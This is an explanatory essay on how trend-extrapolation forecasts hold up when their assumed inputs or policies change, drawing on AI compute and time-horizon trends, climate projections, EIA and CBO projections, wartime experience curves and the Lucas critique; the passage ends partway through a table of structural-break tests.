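# How trend-based forecasts hold up when the policies or inputs they assume change

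## What a trend-based forecast assumes

A trend-based forecast extends past measurements of an outcome, such as the price of solar panels or the performance of AI systems, into the future. The forecaster fits a line to the measurements and reads later values off it. The method takes little effort, works with short records and doesn't require a theory of what causes the outcome.

A trend-based forecast assumes that whatever pushed the outcome up in the past, such as spending or factory output, will keep growing as it did, and that the outcome will keep responding to it in the same way. A recession, a new law or a shortage of parts can upset either assumption. Econometricians, who apply statistics to economic data, have studied these failures for decades and coined most of the terms used to describe them. Forecasters of AI now face the same difficulty because they extrapolate from years in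 which the computing power behind AI grew exponentially, and it is unclear how long that growth will last.

### Fitting the line

Many series grow by a roughly constant percentage. On an ordinary chart such a series curves upwards more and more steeply, but its logarithm rises in a straight line, because equal ratios become equal distances. Forecasters therefore usually fit the line to the logarithm:

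$$\log Y_t = a + \mu t + e_t$$

Here $Y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$, $a$ is the starting level, $\mu$ is the slope and $e_t$ is the gap between a measurement and the line. The most common method, ordinary least squares, finds the $a$ and $\mu$ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps. The slope is the growth rate, and $\log 2/\mu$ is the time the series takes to double.

This section uses an invented example in which an index of a technology's performance has doubled every 7 months for several years. A forecaster who extends the trend another 28 months, or four doublings, expects the index to grow 16-fold.

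The date is the only variable on the right-hand side of that equation. It is a proxy for causes that happened to build up over time, and does not itself cause the index to change.

### The input behind the date

Suppose that the index really depends on an input $X$, for instance money spent on research. The relation that turns the input into the outcome is the response, and the assumed future course of the input is the input path. A simple response has the form

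$$\log Y = b + \omega \log X$$

where $\omega$ is the elasticity, the percentage change in the outcome for a one per cent change in the input. If the input grows at a steady rate $r$, its logarithm at time $t$ is $\log X_0 + rt$. Substituting that into the response gives

$$\log Y_t = (b + \omega \log X_0) + \omega r t$$

This is once more a straight line against time, and its slope, $\mu = \omega r$, is the elasticity multiplied by the growth rate of the input. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, trace the identity to a 1979 paper by Sahal. They study the experience curve, an old finding that the unit cost of many products falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles. They point out that cost forecasts based on production and those based on time are "observationally equivalent" when cumulative production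 grows at a constant rate.

In the invented example, suppose the input doubles every 5.6 months and the elasticity is 0.8. Over 28 months, the input doubles five times and so grows 32-fold. Raising 32 to the power 0.8 gives 16, as before.

If the input's logarithmic growth rate halves on the day of the forecast, an input that was growing 4.4-fold a year now grows 2.1-fold. If the elasticity stays at 0.8, the index then doubles every 14 months and grows only 4-fold. Alternatively, the input could keep its pace while the elasticity falls by a quarter, to 0.6. If both changes happen, the index grows about 2.8-fold.

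| Input growth | Elasticity | Index doubles every | Growth in 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.8 | 7 months | 16-fold |
| Halved | 0.8 | 14 months | 4-fold |
| As before | 0.6 | 9.3 months | 8-fold |
| Halved | 0.6 | 18.7 months | 2.8-fold |

The two failures should be separated because they need different repairs. A forecaster who assumed the wrong input path can put the right path into the same equation and get the right answer. Correcting the inputs does not help if the response to them has changed. A forecaster who predicted the input slowdown exactly but kept the elasticity at 0.8 would still forecast 4-fold growth, while actual growth would be 2.8-fold.

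*Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Castle and Hendry for the Economics Observatory, describes two kinds of forecast failure in British data for 2020. Forecasts of output made in December 2019 did not account for lockdowns and missed by a huge margin. Output and unemployment normally move together closely enough for a model to predict one from the other. Given the actual fall in output, such a model predicted a large jump in unemployment, which never came because the government's furlough scheme protected people's jobs. Adding a term for the scheme brought the predictions of Castle and Hendry's version of the model back in line with actual unemployment.

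### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what will happen if a stated input path or policy holds, while an unconditional forecast averages over all the input paths and policies that might occur. Faust and Leeper (2005), in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, explain the difference with a bus driver whose passengers ask how long the trip will take. The unconditional answer is usually 45 hours. The driver instead replies that it will take 48 hours at 60 miles per hour and 40 hours at 80, allowing for a one per cent chance of a collision at the higher speed. Both conditional forecasts may be accurate, but passengers cannot work out the 45-hour figure from them without knowing how the driver weighs speed against safety.

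Inflation depends on interest rates, which the central bank sets, so the bank's forecasters have to assume a path for them. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), the usual choices are a constant rate or the path that investors expect, and investors have often been wrong. In 2010 and 2011, for example, they expected the Bank of England to tighten policy, but it did not.

In the invented example, 16-fold and 4-fold are both conditional forecasts. An unconditional forecast requires assigning probabilities to the conditions. A forecaster who thinks the two input paths are equally likely, and trusts the response, expects 10-fold growth on average, though neither path produces that figure. Weighting all four rows of the table equally lowers the average to 7.7-fold. People who quote a single number from a trend line seldom say whether they have averaged in this way. Usually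 they have not, and the number is a forecast with the unstated condition that the input keeps growing at rate $r$.

A scenario is an input path, or a set of assumptions that includes one, that someone chooses to study without necessarily assigning it a probability. Analysts compare scenarios to estimate what a policy would do. Here, the effect of slower input growth appears to be the difference between 16-fold and 4-fold. Hendry and Pretis study such comparisons for econometric models and find that whether the estimated difference is unbiased depends partly on whether the model is invariant to the change that the scenario introduces. If slower input growth also lowers the elasticity to 0.6, the correct comparison is between 16-fold and 2.8-fold.

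A response is invariant if it stays the same when the policy or input changes. Invariance can fail because firms and households may behave differently under a new policy, which is the core of the Lucas critique. In *Evaluating Forecasts, Narratives and Policy using a Test of Invariance*, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2017) treat invariance as something forecasters can test before a policy changes.

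A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a simple example in which each value of a series depends on the previous value and a constant. If the constant jumps at some date, the series settles around a new average. Econometricians call this kind of break a location shift.

The choice of model can affect whether a forecaster sees a break in the trend. In the invented example, when input growth halves, the slope of the index against the date also halves, so a forecaster using that plot reports a break. If the forecaster plots the index against the input instead, the new points still fall on the old line but are closer together.

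### Why a good fit to the past does not settle the matter

It would be convenient if a long record and a tight fit showed which row of the table to expect. They do not, and the slope formula explains why. Some of the index's growth might come from improvements that would have arrived whatever happened to the input. Giving these their own trend $g$ changes the response to

$$\log Y_t = b + \omega \log X_t + g t$$

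and the slope against time becomes $\omega r + g$. As long as the input grew steadily, the record fixes this sum and says nothing about how it divides. An elasticity of 0.8 with no separate trend fits the past exactly as well as an elasticity of 0.4 with half the slope in $g$, or an elasticity of zero with all of it there. The three versions part company only when the input changes pace. If input growth halves, they give 4-fold, 8-fold and 16-fold growth.

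Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity, and it is common in practice. In a 2017 study, Lafond and colleagues compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production for 51 products and technologies. They gave the production-based forecasts the true later production figures, an advantage no real forecaster has, yet these forecasts were only slightly more accurate. The difference was small because summing production over the years smooths out its fluctuations, so cumulative production tends to follow a nearly smooth trend over time. An input that had grown unevenly would have allowed a better estimate of the elasticity.

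Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, used American military production in the Second World War, when demand depended on military needs and had little to do with price. Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped steeply by the following spring, while the labour needed per car kept falling more or less throughout. Across many such series, production experience and time did not move together, so the researchers could estimate their effects separately. They attribute the fall in costs roughly equally to experience and time, though the split varied considerably between products. An index with the same even split would match the 8-fold case above, where halving input growth reduces the slope by only a quarter.

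Even this sort of evidence concerns the past elasticity. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, says that a successful forecast from an econometric model requires that there are regularities to capture, that they are informative about the future, that the method captures them, and that it leaves out irregularities that would swamp them. A close fit is some evidence that there was a regularity and that the method found it. Hendry classes whether the regularity will carry over into the future as a characteristic of the economy, which the forecaster's method cannot supply. A good record of past forecasts does not show that the regularity will last either. Castle and Hendry warn in the Economics Observatory article that an incomplete model can forecast well for years until an influence it omits changes.

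### The quantities in AI forecasts

The input in AI forecasts is most often compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. Its usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

One commonly forecast outcome is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A two-hour horizon at 50 per cent means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work unattended for two hours.

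The other relevant outcome is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score.

The standard trend for time horizons has the form of the first equation in this section. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, regressed the logarithm of each model's horizon on its release date, with no compute term. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer an alternative that includes compute. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

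Forecasts from the calendar version usually carry a warning. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, presents its dates as an extrapolation that applies if the fitted trend continues. That condition describes the outcome but not how much compute it would take to get there. To put error bands around such dates, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and measured how far the date of a one-month horizon moved. They state that the resulting ranges leave out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the test tasks resemble real work, and that these two omissions make up most of their uncertainty.

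## How past projections did once their assumed inputs were corrected

A projection can be wrong because of its assumed inputs, its modelled response to them, or both. Evaluators can often tell which once they know the actual inputs. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) separated these two sources of error for climate models published between 1970 and 2007. Their main count covers 17 projections and excludes the one from 2007, because ten years of later temperatures were too few to judge it.

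Each of these projections combined an assumption about human behaviour, in the form of future emissions of carbon dioxide and, in some models, other gases and particles, with a physical calculation of the warming they would cause. Climate scientists convert these emissions into radiative forcing, the change they cause in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it, measured in watts per square metre. Here, forcing is the input and the warming it produces is the response.

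### Temperature against time, then against forcing

The researchers first compared the warming trend in each projection with the observed trend, from publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called the two consistent if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, four had too much warming and three had too little.

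A modeller who guessed emissions wrongly can fail this test even with perfect physics, and in eight of the 17 projections the assumed forcing differed significantly from later estimates of the real one. For the second test, the researchers therefore replaced the date with forcing. They regressed temperature on the forcing that human activity causes, in the models and in the observations, and expressed the slope as an implied transient climate response (implied TCR):

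$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F_{\text{anthro}}}$$

The fraction is the slope of the regression, the change in temperature per unit of human-caused forcing. $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the researchers set at 3.7 watts per square metre. Multiplying the slope by $F_{2\times}$ only converts it to degrees of warming per doubling. A model that warms by 0.5°C for each extra watt per square metre has an implied TCR of 1.85°C, whether that forcing built up over 20 years or 40. The researchers left out volcanic and solar forcing because temperature does not respond proportionally to sudden changes in forcing.

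On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five projections passed after failing the first test, while one did the reverse. Part of the improvement comes from uncertainty in the estimates of past forcing, which widens the margins and makes the second test easier to pass. Two of the five projections that newly passed, from 1977 and 1981, had assumed forcing that was already within the range of those estimates, though near the top of it.

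### Hansen's 1988 projection

James Hansen's group at NASA published three scenarios in 1988. The group described Scenario B, which fell between the high emissions of Scenario A and the drastic cuts of Scenario C, as "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario B overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing grew 27 per cent faster than the average estimate of actual forcing, mainly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, than there turned out to be. Its path for carbon dioxide was close to the real one.

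If warming is proportional to forcing, correcting the input reduces the projection's excess warming from 54 per cent to about 21 per cent (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). Part of the remainder arises because the modelled figures use air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature at sea, which makes modelled trends look too steep. Allowing for the typical difference of 7 per cent brings the excess down to about 13 per cent. Hausfather and colleagues judged Scenario B's response consistent with observations, which means that the remaining gap, though not necessarily zero, is within the uncertainty.

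Each projection also received a skill score on each test. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than a forecast of no change. The 1990 projection below is from the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

| Projection | Assumed forcing | Skill against time | Skill against forcing |
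|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | Grew 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | Grew 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC 1990 | Grew 55% too fast | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | Roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | On the low side, carbon dioxide only | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Average of all projections | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Correcting the inputs did not raise the average, because some projections had reached the right temperature through errors that cancelled. The clearest case is Mitchell's projection, which would have ranked among the best of the 17 on temperature alone. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans absorb and makes the response too strong. They also included only carbon dioxide, which made the input too weak.

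Scenario C has a low score on the second test for a different reason. Its forcing levelled off after 2000, but temperature keeps rising for years afterwards because the oceans warm slowly. Dividing the warming by the change in forcing therefore gives too high a figure, even though the physics is the same as in Scenarios A and B. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the paper, acknowledges in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the correction does not work well for Scenario C. This limits the method's use in studying policy, since it is reliable when an input changes steadily but not when the change stops abruptly.

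The corrected score also addresses only one of the questions people had in 1988. Roger Pielke Jr, a political scientist, commented under Schmidt's post that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy, but that the forecasts still "ran hot". Scenario B did fairly well as a conditional forecast, but a planner who treated it as unconditional would have prepared for 50% more warming than occurred, and a good implied TCR would not have helped.

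### McKitrick's objection

The economist Ross McKitrick argues that Hausfather and colleagues used the wrong kind of regression in the second test. In his tests, temperature tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, but forcing is non-stationary, meaning that disturbances to it accumulate. A regression on a non-stationary series can show a close relation between unrelated variables, and its margins of error can be far too narrow.

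One remedy is to compare year-to-year changes instead of levels. When McKitrick did this for the later models, their responses still did not differ significantly from the observed one. But the uncertainty range around the observed response became so wide that it included zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concludes that the records are too short to measure the response.

The objection weakens the result but does not reverse it, because wider margins make each of the 14 passes less convincing without turning any of them into a failure. McKitrick also concedes that his method discards information about long-run and delayed effects, which matter a great deal because oceans take up heat slowly. A spurious regression is mainly a worry when only the data connect the two series. Physicists had independent reasons to expect this connection, and they published their projections before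 the temperatures were recorded.

His complaint about volcanoes bears more directly on Hansen's projection. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s, and a dip near the start of a record steepens its trend. McKitrick removed the effects of eruptions and of El Niño, the recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, from one temperature record. This lowered the observed trend since 1988 from 0.20°C to 0.15°C a decade, compared with 0.28°C in Scenario B. Once the excess forcing is divided out as before, Scenario B's response is about 10 per cent too strong against the 0.20°C trend and 47 per cent too strong against the 0.15°C trend.

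That is a large swing, though McKitrick's own test found no significant difference between the two observed trends. Scenario B also included volcanic eruptions, so removing them from the observations alone does not compare like with like. The swing does show that 30 years of temperatures can establish little about any single model.

Nic Lewis, in a comment that McKitrick appended to his post, estimates the error in the oldest models. Total forcing has grown more than 50 per cent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970, so an early model that had both temperature and carbon dioxide right must have had a response more than 50 per cent too strong. Hausfather and colleagues agree about the direction of this error, and their estimates for the 1970s models are at the high end of the observed range.

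McKitrick and the researchers he criticizes also agree that most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide. Some had concentrations growing up to twice as fast as they actually did. Future emissions were often harder to forecast than the climate's response to them.

### Projections that assume current law

Some government agencies make projections without trying to predict policy changes. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), which produces the country's official energy statistics, publishes projections in its *Annual Energy Outlook*. The main one, called the Reference case, assumes that current laws and regulations stay as they are and that any with an end date expire.

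The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that the rule causes errors in a predictable direction. New laws have generally reduced energy use per unit of economic output, so the Reference case usually overestimates this energy intensity. It underestimated renewable energy because Congress repeatedly extended wind and solar tax credits that the projections assumed would lapse. Readers can adjust for the direction of these errors without predicting which laws will pass.

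Other errors had little to do with law. From about 2008, drilling companies became much better at extracting gas from shale, and in some years production exceeded even the EIA's special case, which assumed plentiful resources and fast technical progress. Cheap gas then displaced coal, and environmental regulation later closed more coal plants. Electricity prices stayed close to the projections because gas and renewables were cheaper than projected, which offset higher than projected spending on equipment and compliance.

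Year-by-year figures in an earlier EIA review show how suddenly an unforeseen event can make accurate projections inaccurate. The five editions from 2016 to 2020 all projected total energy consumption in 2019 to within 1 per cent. Their projections for 2020, the year of the pandemic, were all between 7 and 8.2 per cent too high, and those for 2021 were about 3 per cent too high.

A projection can also be accurate despite a wrong input if the outcome hardly depends on that input. An older edition of the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* reports an average absolute difference of 52.9 per cent between projected and actual world oil prices, but only 2.9 per cent for petroleum consumption. Consumption may respond little to price over a few years, or other errors may have offset the wrong price, and the averages do not show which. The EIA's latest review does not separate the errors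 by cause either, so it cannot show how accurate the projections would have been under the laws that Congress actually passed.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, sorts revisions to its baseline projections by cause. Legislative changes are the estimated effects of new laws. Economic changes come from new forecasts of such things as growth and interest rates, and technical changes are the rest. By statute, the baseline leaves out future changes in law, and CBO describes it as a benchmark for judging new policies rather than a forecast.

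In January 2001, CBO projected surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6.2 trillion. CBO (2011) attributed $8.5 trillion of the $11.8 trillion swing, or 72 per cent, to legislation. The table compares this with two other revisions. One is the change to the same projection after one year, as broken down by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2002), a research group. The other is from the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026). Minus signs mean smaller surpluses or larger deficits.

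| Revision to the ten-year budget balance | Total | Legislative | Economic | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 to January 2002 | −$4.0tn | −$2.4tn | −$0.9tn | −$0.7tn |
| January 2001 to May 2011 | −$11.8tn | −$8.5tn | −$3.3tn, with technical | |
| January 2025 to February 2026 | −$1.4tn | −$3.4tn | −$0.7tn | +$2.7tn |

CBO warned in 2011 that its division was a very rough approximation. It had recorded each law at the cost it estimated when Congress passed it and had not updated those estimates. It listed the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the 2008 bank rescue, as $189 billion of legislation, and when it later cut that estimate to $19 billion, it recorded the revision as technical. The division also counts the cost of the rescue and of the next year's stimulus act as legislation, although Congress passed both only because of the financial crisis and recession.

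The large technical figure in the last row mostly reflects a change of policy rather than faults in CBO's model. The administration raised tariffs in 2025 without new legislation, and CBO by convention counts unusual administrative actions as projection errors because they can be hard to separate from other influences. CBO estimated that the higher tariffs reduced ten-year deficits by $3.0 trillion. Trade policy has since moved the other way. According to CBO's *Outlook for the Budget and the Economy*, changes up to the end of July 2026 add $0.9 trillion to projected deficits for 2027 to 2036.

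In evaluating its January 2025 projection for fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) made a simple correction for tariff changes by excluding customs duties. The projection had assumed the tariffs then in force and put customs duties at $76 billion, but they came to $195 billion. CBO overestimated the deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included and underestimated it by $13 billion without them. The $13 billion error makes the projection look better than it was, because CBO had underestimated other revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, and the two errors nearly cancelled in the deficit. The correction also ignores the effect of tariffs on other taxes.

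Correcting for new laws does not make distant projections accurate. CBO's 2019 evaluation of its record since 1984 excluded the effects of later legislation and still found that deficit projections had an average absolute error of 1 per cent of GDP for the first full year ahead and 2 per cent four years after that. Overestimates and underestimates roughly balanced over that period, but CBO's 2024 evaluation, which runs to 2023, found that its deficit projections tended to be too high.

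CBO corrects its projections using its own and a congressional committee's estimates of what each law would do, so any mistakes in those estimates stay in the final error. The climate test avoids this weakness because Hausfather and colleagues used independent estimates of actual forcing.

### Falling production costs and the war

Knowing the true input is not enough when it has risen steadily over time, as cumulative production, or experience, usually does, because its effect is then hard to separate from that of time. Lafond and colleagues cite several studies in which estimates of how much each contributed to cost savings were unstable. In one, on renewable energy, adding a time trend sharply reduced the estimated effect of experience. In another, on defects at a car plant, time and experience had effects of opposite sign in weekly data but not in the larger set of daily data.

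Leaving time out of the estimates makes them look steadier but biases them. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) explains that if an analyst fits costs to production alone, every saving that came from research is counted as a saving from production. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) reports that the economist William Nordhaus makes a similar claim, that estimates of the learning effect are generally too high when they ignore progress from other sources.

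Falling costs can also raise cumulative production, because a product that becomes cheaper for any reason sells more. Lafond and colleagues cite a simulation in which costs depended on time and random disturbances but not on experience. The regressions still showed an apparent effect of experience as long as buyers responded to price.

Governments that subsidize a young technology to bring its cost down need to know how much of the decline is caused by growing production and how much would have happened anyway. In a hypothetical example, a product's cost falls by 10 per cent a year while cumulative production grows by 25 per cent a year, both as logarithmic rates. An analyst who attributes the whole decline to production would expect that doubling production growth to 50 per cent would make costs fall by 20 per cent a year. If half of the original decline would have happened anyway, costs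 would fall by only 15 per cent a year.

American production in the Second World War helps with both problems because military needs set demand and output did not grow steadily. Lafond and colleagues assembled 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and Ford vehicles, the overall fall in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They also had to estimate how much of each product manufacturers had made before the records began. Earlier studies had usually assumed exponential growth to do this, which would have fitted wartime production poorly.

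The version that Lafond and colleagues published in 2022 kept their finding of a roughly even split between experience and time. That split does not hold for every factory. An earlier study of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped growing when production slowed, and it rejected cumulative production as the source of the savings. Lafond and colleagues say this result does not generalize in their data. Still, products vary so much that an average over hundreds of them is a poor guide to what a subsidy would do for one.

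The wartime records do not show why experience lowered costs. Workers may have learned on the job, or firms may have spent more on research and equipment as output grew. "Experience" covers anything that rose along with production of the particular good, and "time" covers whatever improved independently of it, such as knowledge from other industries. An analyst who applies the even split between the two to solar panels or computer chips has to assume that each covers much the same mix of causes today as it did in American arms factories in the 1940s.

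## Why a fitted relation can change when policy changes

An economic relation estimated under one policy may not hold under the next, because it sums up many choices that depend on what people expect policy to be. A firm that expects a tax break next year, for example, may put off an investment it would otherwise make today. The way oceans take up heat, by contrast, does not depend on whether governments have promised to cut emissions. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic relations in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and it is now called the Lucas critique. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had presented the same logic in 1938, and Trygve Haavelmo discussed it in 1944. Lucas credited other predecessors too, but he used the argument to criticize the large statistical models that economists were then using to compare policies.

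### Lucas's argument

The models that Lucas criticized have the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ describes the state of the economy, $x_t$ contains outside influences such as tax rates and other policy variables, and $\varepsilon_t$ is a random shock. The function $F$ and its coefficients $\theta$ describe how the economy responds. An analyst estimates $\theta$ from past data, inserts the path of $x$ that a proposed policy implies, and calculates the resulting $y$. This conditional forecast is valid only if $\theta$ stays the same whichever path the analyst inserts.

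Lucas gave reasons to think that it would not:

1. The equations in $F$ summarize decisions by households and firms, such as how much to spend, produce or invest.
2. People make these decisions partly on the basis of what they expect to happen later.
3. What they expect depends on how policy normally behaves.
4. When policy starts to behave differently, people who notice will change their expectations and then their decisions, which changes $\theta$.

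To express this, he described policy by a rule, $x_t = G(y_t, \lambda, \eta_t)$, where $\eta_t$ is a random disturbance and $\lambda$ contains the rule's parameters. One of these might be how far the central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up by a percentage point. The economy then follows

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t)$$

A change in the policy rule $\lambda$ alters both the path of the policy variable $x$ and the coefficients $\theta$, but the standard method accounts only for the change in $x$. A longer record from before the change does not help, because the error is the difference between the true coefficients before and after it. Lucas's argument therefore holds even if the analyst knows the old coefficients perfectly.

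The problem can go unnoticed in ordinary forecasting. Lucas observed that forecasters largely ignored data from before 1947, often re-estimated their equations, and adjusted the intercept when recent errors were all in the same direction. If $\theta$ drifts slowly, these practices can keep forecasts accurate for a few quarters ahead, but they don't show how the economy would behave over many years under a different policy. Lucas thought his critique was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting but fundamental for comparing policies.

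### A worked example: the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In simulations, most of the major models of the time implied that permanently higher inflation would permanently reduce unemployment. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s that it would not.

In Lucas's version of their argument, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When their price rises, they have to guess how much of the rise is particular to their product, which makes extra production worthwhile, and how much is general inflation, which does not. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected, but inflation that everyone expects has no effect. Lucas wrote his equations for output. A simple equivalent for unemployment is

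$$u = u^* - c(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, $u^*$ is unemployment when they are right, and $c$ is the strength of their reaction to a surprise.

Suppose $u^*$ is 6 per cent, $c$ is 0.5, and inflation has varied a little around 2 per cent for years, so people expect 2 per cent. The equation becomes $u = 7 - 0.5\pi$. An economist who doesn't account for expectations will find this line in the data and conclude that 6 per cent inflation would reduce unemployment to 4 per cent.

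If the government then aims for 6 per cent inflation, unemployment does fall to 4 per cent at first, because people still expect 2 per cent. Once they expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 6 per cent. The data now follow a new line, $u = 9 - 0.5\pi$, with the same slope and a higher intercept.

The slope can change too. Lucas's sellers attribute a share $s$ of any unexpected price rise to their own product:

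$$s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the variance of relative prices, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the share $s$ is a half. If the new policy also makes inflation less predictable and $\sigma^2$ triples, $s$ falls to a quarter. Since $c$ is proportional to $s$, $c$ also halves, from 0.5 to 0.25.

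| Policy | Expected inflation | Fitted line | Line's value at 2% inflation | Line's value at 6% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2% | $7 - 0.5\pi$ | 6% | 4% |
| New, equally predictable | 6% | $9 - 0.5\pi$ | 8% | 6% |
| New, less predictable | 6% | $7.5 - 0.25\pi$ | 7% | 6% |

The sellers have the same aims and the same means of production in all three rows.

Adding past inflation to the equation does not solve the problem. Suppose that, under the old policy, 60 per cent of any deviation in inflation carries over to the next year and that people know this. A regression of unemployment on this year's and last year's inflation gives coefficients of −0.5 and +0.3. Their sum is −0.2, which would mean that a permanent one-point rise in inflation permanently reduces unemployment by 0.2 points, but the true long-run effect is still zero. Lucas therefore rejected simulations with the large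 models as tests of Friedman and Phelps's claims.

### One-off actions and changes of regime

The original line remains useful as long as the government keeps its old policy. If inflation happens to reach 3 per cent one year, unemployment falls to 5.5 per cent, as the line predicts. Similarly, when a central bank raises interest rates by the amount its usual rule implies, $\lambda$ stays the same, and past data already include people's reactions to such moves. The critique applies more strongly when the rule itself changes, because people then have a reason to forecast differently.

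Lucas also thought that how well an analyst can forecast the effects of a policy change depends on how the government makes it. If the government announces a new rule that people understand, the analyst has some hope of predicting the new coefficients from past evidence about how $\theta$ varies with $\lambda$. If it makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people learn about the new policy gradually and may at first mistake it for random variation. Lucas believed that no model could forecast the effects of such decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

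Some one-off actions do change behaviour immediately. Households know that an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge will end, so they cut their spending by less than they would if the tax were permanent. The share of disposable income they spend jumps, and a model estimated on ordinary changes in income will mispredict their spending even over the next few quarters.

Conversely, an apparent change of regime may have little effect. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, describes an objection by Christopher Sims, who doubted that people ever treat a policy rule as permanent. If they assign probabilities to a range of rules, they have already allowed for a switch from one to another. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha call policy changes "modest" when they are too small to alter private behaviour in a way that economists can detect.

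### Super exogeneity

In 1983, Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard introduced the term "super exogenous" for policy variables to which the critique does not apply. A policy variable is super exogenous for a response if an analyst can estimate the response without modelling how policymakers set the variable, and if the response stays the same when they change how they set it. In the unemployment example, inflation is not super exogenous, because raising its average from 2 to 6 per cent moves the line.

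Testing for super exogeneity requires a period in which policy changed, because a stable response under unchanged policy is no evidence against the Lucas critique. The analyst looks for a structural break in the equation for the policy variable, then checks whether the equation for the outcome also broke. Carlo Favero and Hendry reviewed this approach in 1992.

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) examined all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. They also tested the demand for money in the United Kingdom, meaning the relation between how much money people hold and influences such as prices and interest rates. They concluded that super exogeneity held for this relation, which refuted the critique in that case, and that numerous studies had refuted it for other relations.

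The survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because few economists had tested the critique's practical importance. *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) cites the survey as showing how hard it is to find careful formal tests. The result for money demand depends on how well the test detects breaks, since a test that often misses real changes will make many relations look invariant. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) reports that Jesper Lindé later used a money demand equation to show that the super exogeneity test performs poorly in small samples.

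### Tests using American monetary policy

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, changed its operating procedures in October 1979, soon after Paul Volcker became chairman. Most later studies find that it also began to react more strongly to inflation around then. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted a rule for its interest rate to data up to October 1979 and found that the rule's typical error more than doubled afterwards, though formal tests for a break gave mixed results.

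They used this episode to compare two kinds of model. Backward-looking models, the kind Lucas criticized, explain inflation and output by their own past values and past interest rates. Forward-looking models include people's expectations of the future and assume that those expectations are rational, meaning consistent with how the economy in the model works. If Lucas's critique matters much in practice, backward-looking models should be less stable.

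Estrella and Fuhrer estimated both kinds on quarterly data from 1966 to 1997. They first kept the coefficients for inflation and output the same throughout, then let them differ before and after a possible break. The table gives p-values, the probability of finding an improvement in fit at least this large if the coefficients had not changed. A small value is evidence of a break.

| Model | Break in 1979 | Breaks in 1979, 1982 and 1987 | One break, date chosen by the data |
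|---|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.0015 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| Forward-looking, simple | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

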